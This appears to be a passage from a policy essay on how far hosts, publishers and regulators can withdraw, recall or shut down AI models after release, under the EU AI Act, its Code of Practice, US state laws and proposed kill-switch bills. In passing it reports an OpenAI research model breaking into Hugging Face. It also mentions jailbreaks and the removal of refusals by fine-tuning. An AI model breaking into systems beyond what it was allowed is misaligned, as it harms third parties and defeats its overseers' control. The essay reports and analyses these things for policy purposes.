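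A host can put a new filter in front of an old model or switch the model off. OpenAI publishes a shutdown schedule for its API. In October 2026 it gave six months' notice that GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, would shut down on 1 April 2027. Customers' fine-tuned versions shut down on the same date as the model they come from, whereas Google cannot switch off the variants people have made from Gemma.

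Hosts can take years to retire a model. OpenAI scheduled the first API version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, to shut down on 23 October 2026, almost two and a half years after its release. In the title of a thread on the OpenAI community forum, a poster gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for GPT-4o in the API and complains that OpenAI didn't give the required notice. Customers want long notice so that they can test a replacement, but the host has to keep protecting the old model against new attacks during those months. In an emergency a host can act much faster, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 in one evening.

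## Laws that require correction after release

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to ask a company to recall an AI model. Meta and Microsoft failed to get back every copy of LLaMA and WizardLM-2, and a legal order would not have helped them. The EU's AI Act covers the most capable models whether or not their weights are public, so a company that publishes weights can have a duty it has no technical means to perform. But many of the Act's duties after release don't require control of the copies, and a company that publishes weights can perform those about as well as one that keeps its model behind an API.

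### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models, such as GPT-6 Astra, from the products built on them, such as ChatGPT, which it calls AI systems. The strictest duties on models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act's *Article 3* defines this as a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold now under review.

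By the rule of thumb of 6 operations per weight per token, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That model would fall below the threshold, and with twice as much training data it would be above it.

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* exempts publishers of open-source models only from keeping technical documentation for regulators and supplying information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a publisher must make the weights public under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The publisher still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the publisher of a powerful open-weight model has the same duties as the provider of a hosted one.

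For these models, *Article 55*, which the website RGPD reproduces, adds duties to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These risks include those from people's use of the model, so the duties continue after release.

Someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Spending $200 to remove a model's refusals is unlikely to qualify. The Act's rules for models therefore place few duties on people who tamper with weights, and their effect depends mostly on what the original publisher does.

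The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

### What a recall means

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company, where necessary and appropriate, to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an official evaluation has raised serious concern about, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the company first, and the Commission can make any promises from those talks binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme case. A company that ignores a request risks a fine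 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, although Article 93 applies both words to models. Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being offered on the market. Recall is any measure aiming to disable a system, take it out of service or get it back from the organisations that use it.

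A company that hosts a model can withdraw or recall it by switching off a server, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 under the US export-control order of June 2026. A company that has released a model's weights can only partly withdraw the model and cannot recall it.

The word "aiming" in the definition of a recall may spare publishers from an impossible duty. Read literally, it requires only an attempt, so a publisher that deletes its page, warns its users and sends takedown requests may have complied even if thousands of copies remain. That would be fair to the publisher but would do little for the public. The definition also covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist's copy might fall outside a recall.

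The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left Article 93 unchanged. It postponed duties on high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the duties on models. It also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model. The office can inspect these developers' premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover.

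This change makes hosted products easier to supervise, because one office can deal with one company about both the model and the chatbot. National authorities usually remain responsible for supervising systems that other companies build on released weights. Correcting a fault in every product that uses Google's Gemma, for example, could involve many companies in many countries.

### Duties under the Code of Practice

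The Act describes its duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. Companies can use the code to show that they comply. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Google and OpenAI agreed to it while Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties". A company that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Omnibus ended the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal legal act, and it notes that following a code does not create a presumption of compliance with the law.

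The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, requires companies to keep gathering information about a model's abilities and effects after release. Its examples include bug bounties, user feedback, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums, software repositories and known malware. A company that runs the model in its own products must also monitor it there.

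A publisher can use several of these methods, but without logs it will learn much less and may have to wait for a victim or investigator to mention its model.

The monitoring duty also lasts only until the company retires the model from the market. Retiring a hosted model ends its use, but a publisher of released weights could arguably end its duty to monitor by taking down the download page, while other people went on using and sharing the weights for years.

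Companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to provide access, so companies that release weights can meet this duty at least as easily as companies that host their models.

The Code also limits how long a company can delay publication of an evaluator's findings, normally to 30 business days. A host can use that time to patch a jailbreak before attackers read about it. A publisher can warn companies that run the model, but the jailbreak will still work on copies whose users do nothing.

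A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

Suppose an attacker uses a model to destroy a water company's control systems on 1 March. A host that finds the attacker's requests in its logs on 3 March has to report by 5 March. A publisher that first reads about its model's role on 20 April has until 22 April, 52 days after the attack. Both reports would meet the deadline, but the later one would give the authorities much less chance to prevent another attack.

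The report should eventually include the inputs and outputs that contributed to the incident. A publisher usually has neither, but the Code lets it record what it does not know.

After the first report, the company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm where possible and to reduce the related risks. A host can patch the jailbreak and resolve the incident, but a publisher that can't reduce the risk from existing copies might, on a strict reading, have to keep sending updates indefinitely. Regulators would probably accept a correction to later versions instead.

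The Code requires safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Among its examples, filtering training data suits released weights better than filtering inputs and outputs. Companies must also keep reducing risks throughout the model's life, and a company that has released the weights can do this only by publishing new versions.

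Each company explains in a report to the AI Office why its model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report when something seriously undermines that explanation, such as an incident or a better testing method. If a deliberate change to the model would undermine it, the company must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. An emergency patch that only makes a filter stricter should not trigger this rule, since it strengthens the case for safety. Loosening a filter might trigger it, so a host may sometimes have to wait before correcting false positives.

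The duty to guard a model against theft ends when the company publishes the weights. It also does not apply to a hosted model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. If open models trail closed ones in overall ability by about as much as they do in hacking, the duty could end within about half a year of a model's launch. This exemption makes sense if the open model is better at everything, but it is riskier if the hosted model is less capable overall and still better at, say, biology.

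The table shows how far each kind of company can perform the duties that continue after release.

| Duty | Company that hosts the model | Company that has released the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the risk report up to date | Fully | Fully |
| Test the model again as methods improve | Fully | Fully |
| Give outside evaluators access | Fully | Fully |
| Monitor use | Fully, if it keeps logs | Partly, from public evidence and its own products |
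| Report serious incidents | Fully | Partly, often late and without logs |
| Strengthen safeguards | Fully | Partly, in new versions only |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | Fully | Partly, on its own page and sites that cooperate |
| Recall the model | Fully | Not at all for copies on private machines |

A publisher can fully perform three of the duties, all of which involve producing information about the model. But stopping an attacker who already has the weights would require control over the attacker's copy.

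### A ban that takes control into account

The Omnibus added a more realistic rule for a narrower problem. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification, if the maker lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct observed or reported misuse.

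The regulation's introductory notes say that a maker's corrective measures must be reasonable given how it released the system, and give open-source releases as an example. Companies that keep effective control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, may have to follow up on cases of misuse.

This avoids ordering a publisher to do the impossible, but it also lets a company reduce its later duties by giving up control. If removing a model's refusals counts as a significant technical modification, the publisher may have no responsibility for images made with altered copies. If it doesn't, a publisher whose safeguards are easy to remove could have trouble showing that they were adequate at release.

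### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, mainly require companies to disclose how they manage severe risks and to report incidents. Neither gives the state a power like Article 93. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024.

| Law | Main scope | Deadline for reporting incidents | Duty to stop a released model |
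|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Models above 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission can request withdrawal or recall |
| SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | None |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, much as in SB 53 | 72 hours | None |
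| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | 72 hours | Developers had to be able to shut down copies they controlled |

The state laws suit released weights better because they require less. A publisher can explain its safety methods and report incidents that it hears about. However, some of the incidents that SB 53 covers make little sense for open models. For example, it covers unauthorised access or changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury, but an open licence authorises access and changes in advance.

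SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. An early version worried open-model developers because they could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded, so publishing a covered model would have broken the law as soon as someone downloaded it. The legislature then limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Under the revised bill, a developer that kept its model behind an API would have had to be able to shut down every copy, while one that released the weights would have had to be able to shut down only the copies on its own servers.

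To compensate for this, the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care before release that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would have become responsible for the result, but the original developer would have remained responsible for cheaper modifications.

Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company favoured transparency because lawmakers did not yet know what form the risks would take. He argues that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

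### Shutdown bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill followed the hacking incident involving an OpenAI model that month (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

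Requiring a kill switch is reasonable for a model that a company runs itself, like the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face. For released weights, the effect depends on which copies the requirement covers. A requirement limited to copies under the developer's control, as in SB 1047, won't stop people who have downloaded the model from using it. If the requirement covers every copy, no developer can comply after publishing the weights, so the law becomes a ban on releasing the most powerful models openly. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

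The bill had not become law by late November. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Senators have also negotiated a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Blocking a model before release works equally well for hosted and open models, because the developer still holds the only copy. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could end SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

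Amodei's June essay compares AI models to aircraft and proposes that regulators be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Only blocking would work for released weights. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November 2026, outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced AI. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

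These measures mostly apply while a company is developing a model, so they could also affect models whose weights the company later publishes. Their prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, may push for a bill but could meet resistance from the White House.

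### Two answers to the mismatch

One answer is to place the important duties on developers before release, and any later duties on whoever runs the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for the first part in *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They propose levels of openness, with developers publishing weights only if they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They add that the EU's Code already tends towards this approach, because it encourages publishers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on a model.

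A staged release fits this approach. The Code mentions offering a model at first through an API, or only to vetted users, and widening access based on what monitoring reveals. A developer could then find and correct some weaknesses while it still controls every copy, though the eleven days Moonshot planned for Kimi K3.1 Pro were too few to catch FAR.AI's jailbreak.

After release, the companies that run open models for customers could filter requests, keep logs and ban accounts, much as OpenAI does for its own models. The Omnibus's rule on sexual images already requires more of companies with effective control. Such duties would affect many users of the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run them themselves, but would not affect someone who runs a small model at home or a criminal group that rents its own hardware.

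The other answer is to accept that laws requiring correction favour closed models, because companies can correct them. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI comes close to this view when he argues that developers should not publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities. An airline regulator would not approve an aircraft that its maker could never ground, and on this view a dangerous model should not get special treatment just because it cannot be recalled.

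Critics say such rules would give leading companies a commercial advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Anthropic sells hosted models, so it would probably gain from rules that open competitors can't follow. That is a reason to examine its proposals carefully, but released weights would still be hard to recall.

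In *An open letter to Dario*, software engineer Gold (2026) proposes the opposite law, which would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold argues that this would slow AI development, at a real sacrifice to companies like Anthropic. The law might slow development if companies could no longer earn enough from one model to pay for the next, but it would also remove the adaptation buffer that defenders use to prepare.

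In practice, the two answers lead to similar results for the most dangerous models. A fair test before release has to consider what attackers can do afterwards, and the Code explicitly includes fine-tuning attacks. The same model could then pass as a hosted product protected by classifiers and account bans, but fail as downloadable weights. A model below the danger threshold would pass in either form, and the law would not need to favour one over the other.

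Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Countries can differ in the same way. Most leading open-weight models come from China, and the AI Act applies only to models that companies offer on the EU market. The Commission could keep a Chinese developer from offering a model there, but people in Europe could still download the weights from a server outside the EU.
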